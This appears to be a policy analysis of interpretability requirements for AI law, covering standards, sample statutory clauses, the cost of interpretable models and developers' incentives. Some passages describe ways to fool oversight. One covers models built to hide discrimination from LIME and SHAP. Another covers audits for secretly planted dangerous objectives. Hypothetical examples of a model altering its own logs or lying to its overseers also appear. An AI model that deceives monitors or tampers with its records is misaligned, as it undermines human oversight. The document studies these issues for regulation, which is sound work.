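Standards bodies use "interpretability" in nearly opposite ways. In its 2023 risk management framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "explainability" for the mechanisms behind a system's operation and "interpretability" for what its output means in context. If Heron rates a loan "7" and the user knows this is a risk score out of ten, the output is largely interpretable in NIST's sense. But a 2020 technical report on AI testing from ISO and IEC defines interpretability as the level of understanding of how the underlying technology works. A statute that required interpretability "as defined by NIST" would not cover a system's mechanisms.

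The ISO/IEC vocabulary for AI, published in 2022, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. Heron can produce a fluent list of factors for anything it does, but the definition includes no test of whether those factors influenced the result. NIST came closer to addressing this in a 2021 paper that listed "explanation accuracy" as one of four principles, meaning that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output.

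"Verification" is even more flexible. In ISO's general usage, it means confirming with objective evidence that something meets its specified requirements. If the specification requires only that Heron answer within two seconds, an engineer can verify Heron by timing its answers.

| Wording | Object | Audience | What the explanation must convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | High-risk system | Businesses that use it | Enough to interpret the output and use it appropriately |
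| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on a system's output | Person affected | The AI's role and the decision's main elements |
| GDPR, as read in C-203/22 | Automated decision | Person affected | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| NIST, "interpretability" | System's output | Mainly users | What the output means in context |
| ISO/IEC, "explainability" | System's results | People in general | The important factors |

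None of this wording sets a numerical threshold or a method for checking whether an explanation is true.

### Scoring explanations against the law

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to supply the missing numbers. They rated ten post-hoc explanation methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether similar inputs get similar explanations. They then decided which of these properties each article of the Act requires. On their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must be short, stable and faithful, but needn't set out the model's full rationale, whereas technical documentation must.

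To calculate a score for Article 86, they divided each rating by five, took a weighted average for each of faithfulness, robustness and simplicity, and averaged the three results. The table applies their formula to SHAP, which estimates Shapley values; Anchors, which produces short if-then rules; and LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
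|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Anchors came second of the ten methods, although it got the lowest possible rating for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues consider mandatory under Article 86. Its short rules raised its average score enough to offset the instability. A law that used such a score should set a minimum for each property, or a developer could make up for false explanations by keeping them brief. The scale can also mislead, because a method with none of the properties would be rated 1 on each and still score 0.2.

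The researchers used ChatGPT to produce the first ratings, then changed every one after reviewing the literature. They warn that the scores don't prove legal compliance. The rankings held when the researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but the ratings are judgements and probably matter more than the weights.

The study didn't test a language model, and these methods suit language models poorly. If Heron rates a 500-word CV, SHAP can estimate how much each word raised or lowered the rating. It might show that "captain" added four points, but not whether it did so because the word suggests leadership or because it suggests that the applicant is a man.

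### How developers can fool an explanation method

The explanation methods LIME and SHAP change a model's input many times and record how the output changes. Many of the altered inputs are unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated by race on real cases but used harmless factors when they detected an altered input. LIME's explanations then usually listed the harmless factors. The technique also worked on SHAP, but less effectively.

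Later researchers made the altered inputs more realistic, which makes the trick harder to carry out. Others found new weaknesses, including in explanations of the kind the Court of Justice suggested. A developer can train a model so that these explanations look fair for most people, while a tiny change to an application gives some applicants a much easier route to approval. Sovrano and colleagues rate LIME at 1 and SHAP at 4 for resistance to manipulation. The 4 seems generous for a legal test, since the company that chooses the model may have a reason to cheat.

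The explanation could be wrong even if nobody cheated, because Heron may treat a CV with half its words missing differently from any CV that a person would send.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

In June 2024, SB 1047 would have required a safety protocol that provided "reasonable assurance" that the developer wouldn't produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. In August, its author changed the standard to "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave unexpectedly and developers can't foresee every harm. Reasonable care was also a familiar standard, since courts use it in most negligence cases.

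A "reasonable assurance" standard depends on how confident anyone can be about the model, while a "reasonable care" standard depends on how the developer behaved. Suppose a model sometimes alters its own logs, and its developer has run every test its rivals run without finding out why. The developer would struggle to give reasonable assurance about the model because it can't explain this behavior. But it might well have taken reasonable care, because no sensible company could have done more to find the explanation.

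Zvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that under the new standard of reasonable care, nobody ever has to "prove" anything. That is a fair description of the standard but slightly overstated for the whole bill. The version that legislators passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), still banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk, however careful its developer had been.

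Courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered, among other things, how its safety protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. If none of those companies examined their models' internals, a developer that skipped this work would look no worse than the rest. So a legislature that wants more interpretability work than the industry already does can't rely on "reasonable care" alone.

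Two other parts of the bill are worth copying almost unchanged into an interpretability law. The protocol had to state its requirements specifically enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them, and the developer had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

### Three sample clauses

The first sample clause uses a numerical score:

> A developer may release a covered model only if the model keeps at least 95% of its score on the agency's tests when its list of labelled features is substituted for its activations at every layer.

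A developer could meet this definition without understanding anything about the model. It could treat every number in the activations as a separate feature and label them "number 1", "number 2" and so on. Substituting these features would leave the model unchanged, so the developer would score 100%. To prevent this, the agency would have to limit how many features can be active at once, and check that someone who reads a label can predict when the feature will activate. Each of these checks needs its own threshold. Even if an honest developer scored 95%, the missing 5% could be in the area that matters, such as deception.

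The clause would also become outdated quickly. If passed in early 2025, it would have committed developers to something like sparse autoencoders just as Google DeepMind's researchers were losing confidence in them. Probably no current frontier model would meet it, since substituting features at a single layer made GPT-4 noticeably worse, and doing so at every layer would compound the errors.

The second clause uses blind audits:

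> A developer may release a covered model only if independent auditors, using any method, find no dangerous objective in it and correctly classify at least 95% of the copies that the agency has secretly given such an objective and at least 95% of the control copies.

"Dangerous objective" is vague, although the agency would gradually define it through its choice of planted objectives. This clause should remain useful longer than the first because auditors can adopt new tools without a change in the law. If the control copies were exact duplicates of Heron, auditors could find the altered ones just by comparing files, so the agency would have to give each control copy some harmless extra training.

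If Heron had developed a dangerous objective by itself, every control copy would probably have it too. Auditors who reported it would be wrong according to the agency's answer key, so they might learn to ignore anything that all the copies share, including natural faults. The agency should therefore investigate what auditors report in the control copies before it marks those reports as false alarms. It should also include copies of other developers' models.

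The test would also take a lot of work. Teams in Anthropic's experiment had three days. If one team spent that long on each copy, it would need more than three years to audit 400 copies, so auditors would need many teams or automated tools. No published experiment comes close to this scale. If the auditors answered correctly on 190 of the 200 altered copies, their true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 91% to 98%. Whether Heron passed would depend largely on how well the agency hid the objectives.

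The third clause requires proof:

> A developer may release a covered model only if software approved by the agency has checked a proof that the model has every property in Schedule 1, for every input within the limits stated there.

This definition is the least vague of the three, provided the schedule gives each property as a formula. But the agency has no formula for "does not deceive its overseers", so it would have to omit that property or replace it with a narrower one. Developers would lobby for easy properties, such as a maximum length for answers, which a simple counter outside the model can enforce. The counter would satisfy a clause about the system but shouldn't satisfy one about the model, so whether Heron passes could depend on which of those two words the clause uses.

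The developer would need a new proof after every change to the weights, and limits written for text might not suit a model that also accepts video. Every frontier developer could satisfy a schedule that listed only trivial properties if the clause covered the whole system, but none could satisfy a schedule that ruled out deception.

### What a 95% accurate test would let through

Suppose 10% of the models that developers submit are dangerous, and a test gives the right answer 95% of the time for both dangerous and safe models. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

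| | Pass | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Safe | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

About 0.6% of the models that pass are dangerous (5 of 860), and about 32% of those refused are safe (45 of 140). If 20 models passed each year, a dangerous one would get through about once every nine years. Whether that is acceptable depends on what "dangerous" means, since it would be a good rate for models that give bad financial advice but a terrible one for models that could help someone start a pandemic.

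The share of refused models that are safe depends heavily on how many submitted models are dangerous. If only 1% were dangerous, about 84% of refused models would be safe. Developers would complain, with some justification, and the agency would face pressure to relax the test. A refusal should therefore lead to a closer examination instead of a permanent ban.

But a second chance can also let a dangerous model pass. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing the model, a developer that tries five times has a 23% chance of getting it through, and one that tries 14 times has a slightly better than even chance. The chances are lower if the test gives the same model the same result every time, but a developer can alter the model slightly before each attempt. The law should make developers report every attempt, and the agency should demand stronger evidence after each refusal.

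### Why accuracy on planted faults may not carry over

The 95% detection rate would have to be measured on planted faults, which may be easier to find than natural ones. People can also plant only the kinds of faults they can imagine, so a test that catches all of those may miss others. If the test caught only 60% of natural faults, 40 of the 100 dangerous models would pass. About 4.5% of approved models would then be dangerous, nearly eight times the rate implied by 95% detection.

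Auditors' expectations also affect how many faults they find. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a target, much as airport screeners do. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. Auditors who know that half the copies have a planted fault will probably search longer than they would with a model they expect to be safe. The agency could plant faults in a smaller share of the copies, but it would then need many more copies to measure the detection rate.

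Developers would also change their training in response to the test. If an agency measured the test's accuracy only once, before the law took effect, its estimate would be based on models that nobody had yet tried to get past the test. The agency would need to keep checking approved models and lower its estimate whenever one turned out to have a fault the auditors had missed.

### A fixed test or a duty that an agency keeps up to date

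A legislature could put a complete test in the statute. Developers would know what they had to do before spending billions on training, and a lax or hostile official couldn't quietly change the test. But developers could optimize for a fixed test, and legislatures are slow to fix their mistakes. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom took a year to sign a replacement, SB 53, which was much weaker. He wrote in his veto message that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself" (quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

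Alternatively, the statute could state a general duty and leave the test to an agency, much as aviation law leaves the details to recognised standards. For example, the statute could require developers to show, by the best methods available, that a model has no dangerous hidden objective. The agency could adopt blind audits now and replace them when a better test appeared. But Heron's developer might start training under one test and finish under another. Companies would also lobby the agency, and a short-staffed agency might rely on the companies' experts to write the standard.

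California has tried to limit this discretion. SB 1047 would have let an agency update the bill's computing-power threshold, but not its $100 million cost threshold. If the agency did nothing, the old computing-power threshold would have stayed in force. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer", but told the attorney general to aim for simple definitions that outsiders can verify. The enacted law only has a state department recommend definition changes to the legislature.

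American drafters also have to consider how courts will interpret the statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges needn't defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. If Congress required "interpretable" models without defining the term, a judge could reject the agency's definition and adopt another. Congress can reduce that risk by expressly giving the agency power to define the term.

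The general duty is the better choice for the measure and the threshold, because the science is changing too fast to fix either in a statute. The statute should still settle questions that don't depend on the latest tools, such as whether the duty covers the model or the system, who carries the burden of proof, who chooses the auditors, what access they get, and when a changed model needs a new test. It could also require that any test the agency adopts as a replacement catch at least as many faults as the old one on the same secret set of models. An official who wanted to weaken the standard would then need evidence as well as a new regulation.

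## What interpretability costs in capability

A developer facing a strict interpretability rule could study its existing model or build a different kind that is easier to understand. Studying the existing model takes staff and computing power but does not make it less capable. Building a replacement may mean selling a weaker model or spending far more to train one that is just as good.

Inspection takes fairly little computing power. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its small open Gemma 2 models. Training them took about 15% as much computing power as training Gemma 2 9B, one of the models they explain. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* that a developer must either train separate autoencoders for many layers, at substantial extra cost, or cover only a few.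 A frontier developer could still afford the extra cost. The bigger drawback is how much the autoencoders leave out, which is why some researchers would rather change the model.

### Rudin's case for simple models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth, at least for data whose columns are already meaningful. One of her examples was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Florida, three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. They predicted rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

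Her explanation is that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple. Statisticians call this group of models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to argue against post-hoc explanations, because even a perfect explanation describes only one arbitrary member of the set, and another training run could produce an equally good model that works differently inside.

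Rudin also suggested a mandate that no opaque model be used for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs as well. A milder version would only require companies to report how well interpretable alternatives perform. The strict version would apply to courts and lenders but wouldn't rule out using Heron, because no interpretable model performs nearly as well.

One reason is that Heron has no labelled columns. Another is that rearrest and loan default depend a good deal on luck and on facts missing from the data, so even a simple model can predict them about as well as any model can. Language models kept improving at predicting text as developers enlarged them, so they evidently weren't near such a limit. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that the older transparent models were insufficient for complex language tasks. It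 describes newer designs as more promising, and researchers have now measured several of them.

### Models with most of their weights removed

The largest measured penalty comes from OpenAI research. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained, so each unit connected to only a few others.

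The researchers judged interpretability on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they disabled as much of the model as they could while it still performed well, and counted the connections that remained. The sparse models' circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had nine connections. One unit detects the opening mark, another records which kind it is, and a later step copies that kind to the end of the text.

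Sparse models, in which most weights are zero, took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar capability, partly because of how computer chips work. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on anything less regular, such as weights scattered among zeros. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for the wiring that routes each weight separately. Gao and colleagues conclude that training a frontier model this way will be infeasible. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

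Even these small models remain largely unexplained. The researchers spent about a day each working out the circuits for three tasks by hand, and found that harder tasks still spread some concepts over several units. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models. It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, which a statute shouldn't do. If 999 weights in 1,000 were zero, the model would count as at least 99.9% interpretable even if nobody understood any of the others.

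### Models with few active features

Another approach, which gives up less capability, keeps the weights but lets only a few units activate at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories and allowed 8 of the 8,192 units in each layer's main processing block to be active for each token. To test whether the units were interpretable, they had another AI model describe what activates a unit, then use the description to guess which of 20 new examples would activate it. Over 100 units, the guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicted the stories equally well and 50% expected by chance.

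The ordinary model had only an eighth as many units per layer, but making a model sparser takes less extra width than that suggests. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that when the active units are cut from 64 to 8, a layer needs to be only about 2.3 times as wide to predict text equally well. That estimate is based on children's stories, which are among the easiest texts to predict, and it may not hold for harder text.

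Mack and colleagues tried a related design, the ParityTransformer, on ordinary web text with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Before the main processing step in each layer, the model has to express its activations as a short list of features from a very large fixed dictionary. An ordinary model reached a given level of accuracy after 3 billion tokens of training, while the constrained one needed 20 billion, or 6.7 times as many. Each token also took 1.22 times as long to process, so training cost about 8 times as much in total. At 205 million parameters, the same calculation gives about 14 times. (The paper quotes a range of 8 to 14 times for the larger model, but its tables suggest that the 14 belongs to the smaller one.)

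The extra training had mixed results. Researchers could change the model's answers on three well-studied tasks with fewer edits than they needed using autoencoder features. But when an AI model described the features and tested its descriptions, the descriptions scored 0.80, compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of autoencoder on an ordinary model. The design also doesn't constrain attention, which transformers use to move information between words.

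A frontier developer might not have enough text for this method. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and 6.7 times that is about 100 trillion.

### A model with a layer of named concepts

Steerling-8B is the largest of these models, with 8 billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues built it at Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, so the results below are the developer's own claims.

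Guide Labs labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts, then added a concept layer just before the model's output. The score of each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts the model learned by itself, and a remainder. For example, if the word "insulin" gets a score of 10, 6 points might come from a concept labelled "diabetes treatment", 3 from unnamed concepts and 1 from the remainder.

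The company says the concept layer reduces capability by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. To support this, it trained smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. But the layer made up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters and only 4% of Steerling's, so the small models looked unusually bad and the larger ones appeared to improve quickly. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Training Heron would also take about 1,600 times as much computing power as training Steerling did, so the claim would have to hold at a scale far beyond the evidence.

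On seven benchmarks, Steerling averaged 51.6, while six other open models of similar size scored between 48.2 and 67.3. Guide Labs describes this as within about 10% of their average, and says the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The gap was wider between versions trained to follow instructions. Steerling averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the average of 45.4 for five competitors. Nobody trained an identical 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer, so it is hard to say how much of either gap is due to the layer and how much to less training.

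Guide Labs' claim about interpretability needs more scrutiny than its benchmark results. The company reports that about 89% of the output comes through the concept layer, but that figure includes the unnamed concepts. An examiner could therefore know exactly how much a concept contributed without knowing what it is. Removing the remainder would have raised the figure to 100%, but the company kept it because the model performed much worse without it.

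The concept layer also explains only the last step, because an ordinary opaque transformer still determines which concepts are activated. If such a model were asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the layer might show that a concept for Texan cities contributed to the answer "Austin", but not how the model identified the state. If Heron had a concept layer and lied to its overseers, they could see which concepts the lie expressed but might learn nothing about why it lied.

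Anthropic got a similar result in 2022 with a design intended to make each unit respond to one thing. The share of units that people could easily explain rose from 35% to 60%, with almost no loss in performance. But the researchers suspected that the model had kept other concepts in a form that was harder to see. Regulators should therefore be suspicious of any constraint that barely reduces performance, because it may have little effect on how the model works.

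### Turning extra computing power into delay

Suppose an interpretable design needs k times as much computing power to match an ordinary model, and the effective computing power available to a developer grows g-fold each year. After t years the developer has g^t times as much as today, so it can match today's ordinary model when g^t = k. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln k / ln g

If g is 5, a 10-fold penalty delays capability by about 1.4 years and a 100-fold penalty by about 2.9 years. The extra 15% that Gemma Scope needed would delay it by about a month.

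The value of g is uncertain. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Better algorithms were halving the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Multiplying 5 by 2.8 gives a combined rate of 14. The table shows the delay in years for each rate.

| Penalty | Better algorithms only (g = 2.8) | More computing power only (g = 5) | Both (g = 14) |
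|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold (ParityTransformer, 1.3 billion parameters) | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 14-fold (ParityTransformer, 205 million) | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 100-fold (weight-sparse, low estimate) | 4.5 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 1,000-fold (weight-sparse, high estimate) | 6.7 | 4.3 | 2.6 |

The formula's estimate of a lag of a year or two rests on several generous assumptions. If the estimate is right, the lag might be bearable. In December 2026, a developer 1.4 years behind would be selling models roughly as good as the best of mid-2025, which many businesses were happy to pay for at the time.

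It assumes that the interpretable design benefits from every advance. Engineers develop most of their techniques for ordinary models, and some won't transfer to interpretable ones. If effective computing power grows fivefold a year for ordinary models but only fourfold for interpretable ones, the gap widens by nearly two months every year. A developer that starts 1.4 years behind would be about 2.1 years behind after five years.

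It also assumes that the developer can keep paying for the same growth in computing. Customers and investors may leave a company whose models are worse than its rivals', and it could then no longer fund that growth. This risk is much smaller if the law binds every competitor, although foreign ones may escape it.

The penalty may also change with scale. It fell from 14-fold to 8-fold as the ParityTransformer grew. Two points are far too few to support an extrapolation, though a line through them would put the penalty at about 1.2-fold for a model with a trillion parameters. Weight-sparse models might get worse with scale, since Gao and colleagues share Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry that capable models may be impossible to describe simply.

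The formula covers the cost of training but not the cost of serving customers. If Heron costs $200 million a year to run, a weight-sparse version with a 100-fold penalty would cost $20 billion a year, 20 times the company's revenue. A concept layer like Steerling's would probably add only a few percent.

### The case against designed structure

The history of AI gives some reason to expect that interpretable designs will remain less capable. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built around human knowledge. Chess researchers tried for decades to program in expert understanding of the game, but the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied mostly on searching enormous numbers of positions. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but people have to keep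 adding to it for it to improve, whereas search and learning get better as computing power grows.

Steerling's list of named concepts is the kind of structure Sutton criticized. People and their software chose the list before training, and the model still needed unnamed concepts and a remainder to cover what the list left out. Sutton's argument is weaker against sparse designs, which limit how many connections or features a model uses but let training determine what they represent. The argument also doesn't apply to all human-designed structure, since attention became standard because it makes good use of more computing power.

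Orgad and colleagues list hallucination, bias and vulnerability to adversarial inputs among the failures that persist or get worse as models grow. They think interpretability could help because it can show why a model fails, which a benchmark can't.

### What developers could gain

Understanding a model can help its developer find bugs. One of Gao and colleagues' models had the task of closing a list with the correct number of brackets, either one or two. Its circuit estimated how deeply the list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause an error, and it did. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so studying a cheap, readable model had revealed a fault in a type of model that people use.

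Interpretability could also make training more efficient. Orgad and colleagues cite robotics researchers who identified which training examples hurt performance, and got leading results with 33% of the original data. A similar saving in language models could offset a threefold penalty. Nobody has shown that this is possible, and a few bad demonstrations probably hurt a robot's performance more than a few bad web pages hurt Heron's.

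Fixing a fault directly would take fewer resources than retraining the whole model, and retraining may also introduce new faults. The evidence for this is still weak. Guide Labs tested whether it could make Steerling write about a chosen concept by strengthening that concept inside the model. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines relevance and quality, this method scored 1.15 after special training, while asking an earlier version of the model for the concept scored 1.16.

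The commercial gain might come from customers who have to explain their decisions. Sengupta and colleagues accept that designing for interpretability trades off against raw capacity, but they don't measure the size of that tradeoff or the demand they expect from buyers and insurers. A hospital or bank might well prefer a weaker model that it can audit, particularly for a narrow job that doesn't need the best model's extra ability. But as long as regulators let banks rely on containment, an interpretable model gives its developer access to few customers that Heron couldn't already reach.

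### What different requirements would cost

A law could require developers to inspect their models and give auditors access with little loss of capability, since the models wouldn't change. Rules that keep written reasoning readable would also cause little loss for now, though the loss could grow if rivals' models improve by reasoning in vectors instead. Gao and colleagues suggest another form of inspection, in which developers train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one on a narrow subject such as deception, with links that translate between the two. They have tried this only on very small models, so a law shouldn't require it yet.

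A rule that required a concept layer or sparse features would set developers back much further, because they would have to train new models from scratch. They would lose about one to two and a half years, based on the ParityTransformer's figures, and would still understand only part of the model. Steerling suggests that a concept layer could cause a smaller setback, but it also explains less. Requiring weight-sparse models would set developers back several years and make the models too expensive to run, so the requirement would in practice be a ban.

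No known frontier model could meet a rule requiring a full explanation of how it works. Neither could any model designed to be interpretable, even those that can do little more than complete a line of Python.

These estimates rest on small models, and mostly on tests by the models' own designers. Rudin's milder proposal would help. A law could require each frontier developer to spend 1% of its training budget on two models, one interpretable and one ordinary, trained on the same data, and to publish the difference. For Heron's developer, that would pay for two models, each trained with about eight times as much computing power as Steerling, and at g = 5 it would delay progress by about two days.

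## How rival developers and states would respond

Complying with an interpretability rule takes a developer time, and a rival can use that time to win the developer's customers. Companies would therefore weigh the rule against the lead they would lose by obeying it, and governments would do the same for their AI industries.

### When obeying pays

A developer that cares only about money will obey if

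p × F > V

where p is the chance that the authorities catch a violation, F is the penalty, and V is the value of the lead it gives up by complying.

Suppose Heron's maker has one rival, and each earns $1 billion a year when neither is ahead. A developer that skips the required interpretability work can release its next model sooner and take $300 million of the other's sales. Before any penalty, Heron's maker would earn the following, in millions of dollars.

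| | Rival obeys | Rival skips the work |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's maker obeys | 1,000 | 700 |
| Heron's maker skips the work | 1,300 | 1,000 |

Heron's maker would earn $300 million more by violating the law, whatever its rival does. California's maximum fine of $1 million wouldn't deter it even if the authorities caught every violation. At the FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day, a year's violation would cost $365 million, and the company would obey if it thought the chance of being caught was above 82%. A year's ban on sales would be a stronger deterrent, since the company would obey if it thought that chance was above 23% when the rival obeys, or 30% when the rival doesn't.

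If both developers skip the required work, each earns $1 billion, the same as if both comply. If a rule really binds both, neither loses sales to the other, so a company can sincerely ask for a law it wouldn't follow alone.

The chance of detection, p, is the hard part. An agency can easily tell whether a developer has filed its evidence, but it may not be able to tell whether the developer trained Heron so that problems don't show up in an inspection. If p is 5%, the fine would have to exceed $6 billion to deter cheating, which is more than Heron's maker could pay. Raising a fine beyond what a developer can pay adds no deterrence, so only better inspection would help.

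### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

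A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1 race in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

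s = μ / (en)

or 1 if that is smaller. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
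| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, and less enmity makes it safer. A higher μ also makes it safer, because a team then gains relatively little by skimping on safety. A rule that makes developers build a weaker kind of model is like a low μ, since anyone who evades it gains a large advantage. Developers would gain much less by evading a rule that only requires inspection.

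"Racing to the Precipice" models a race to build AI and finds, surprisingly, that the risk of disaster rises when developers know each other's capabilities. With two bitter rivals and μ (the importance of capability relative to skimping on safety in winning the race) set to 2, the risk is zero when neither knows its own or its rival's capability and 42% when each knows both. This counts somewhat against laws that make developers publish their models' capabilities, but the paper's analysis leaves out the regulator, who can't act without such information.

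The model also assumes that one team wins everything and that everyone judges the risk correctly. Real developers release a new AI model every few months and disagree strongly about the danger. The percentages show the direction of each factor's effect, but they are not predictions.

### How companies respond to existing rules

Companies mostly obey AI rules that place little burden on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign.

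A company can also meet the wording of a law without serving its purpose. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. He infers that the company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to. That may be harsh, since lawyers have good reasons to word a legal filing differently. But he also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. An interpretability report would be easier to game than most, because so few people could detect it.

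Developers may also aim their research at passing the test. The clearest case so far is Meta's second place in April 2025 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation, but released a different version to the public. A regulator should check that the model on sale is the one it tested by comparing fingerprints of their weights.

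If a rule covers only release, a developer can withhold a model and still use it internally. Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 out of caution, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A developer could also hold back a model to avoid an interpretability rule, while using it to build the next one.

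Some companies respond to regulation by withholding products from a market. In 2024 Meta kept its image-reading Llama models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy in 2023 after a privacy order, then made changes and returned within about a month. Withdrawal can therefore be a stage in bargaining, and a regulator that gives in at once may win fewer concessions than it could have.

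Moving abroad is less useful for avoiding AI laws than for avoiding limits on investment or chips, because most AI laws apply to any company that sells its product in the country, wherever the company is based. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 after the US government began scrutinizing American investors in Chinese AI.

A rule on which models can be offered in a country is harder to enforce when a developer publishes its weights abroad. In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company said European law didn't apply to it. The order could restrict the app, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights and run the model.

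Lawsuits and lobbying often come first. In Colorado, Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. The state replaced it with a law based on notices before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The trade group CCIA unsuccessfully asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill. CCIA also claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but this figure rests on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

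### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Breaking the promise carried no legal penalty, and keeping it became a greater competitive disadvantage as rivals caught up.

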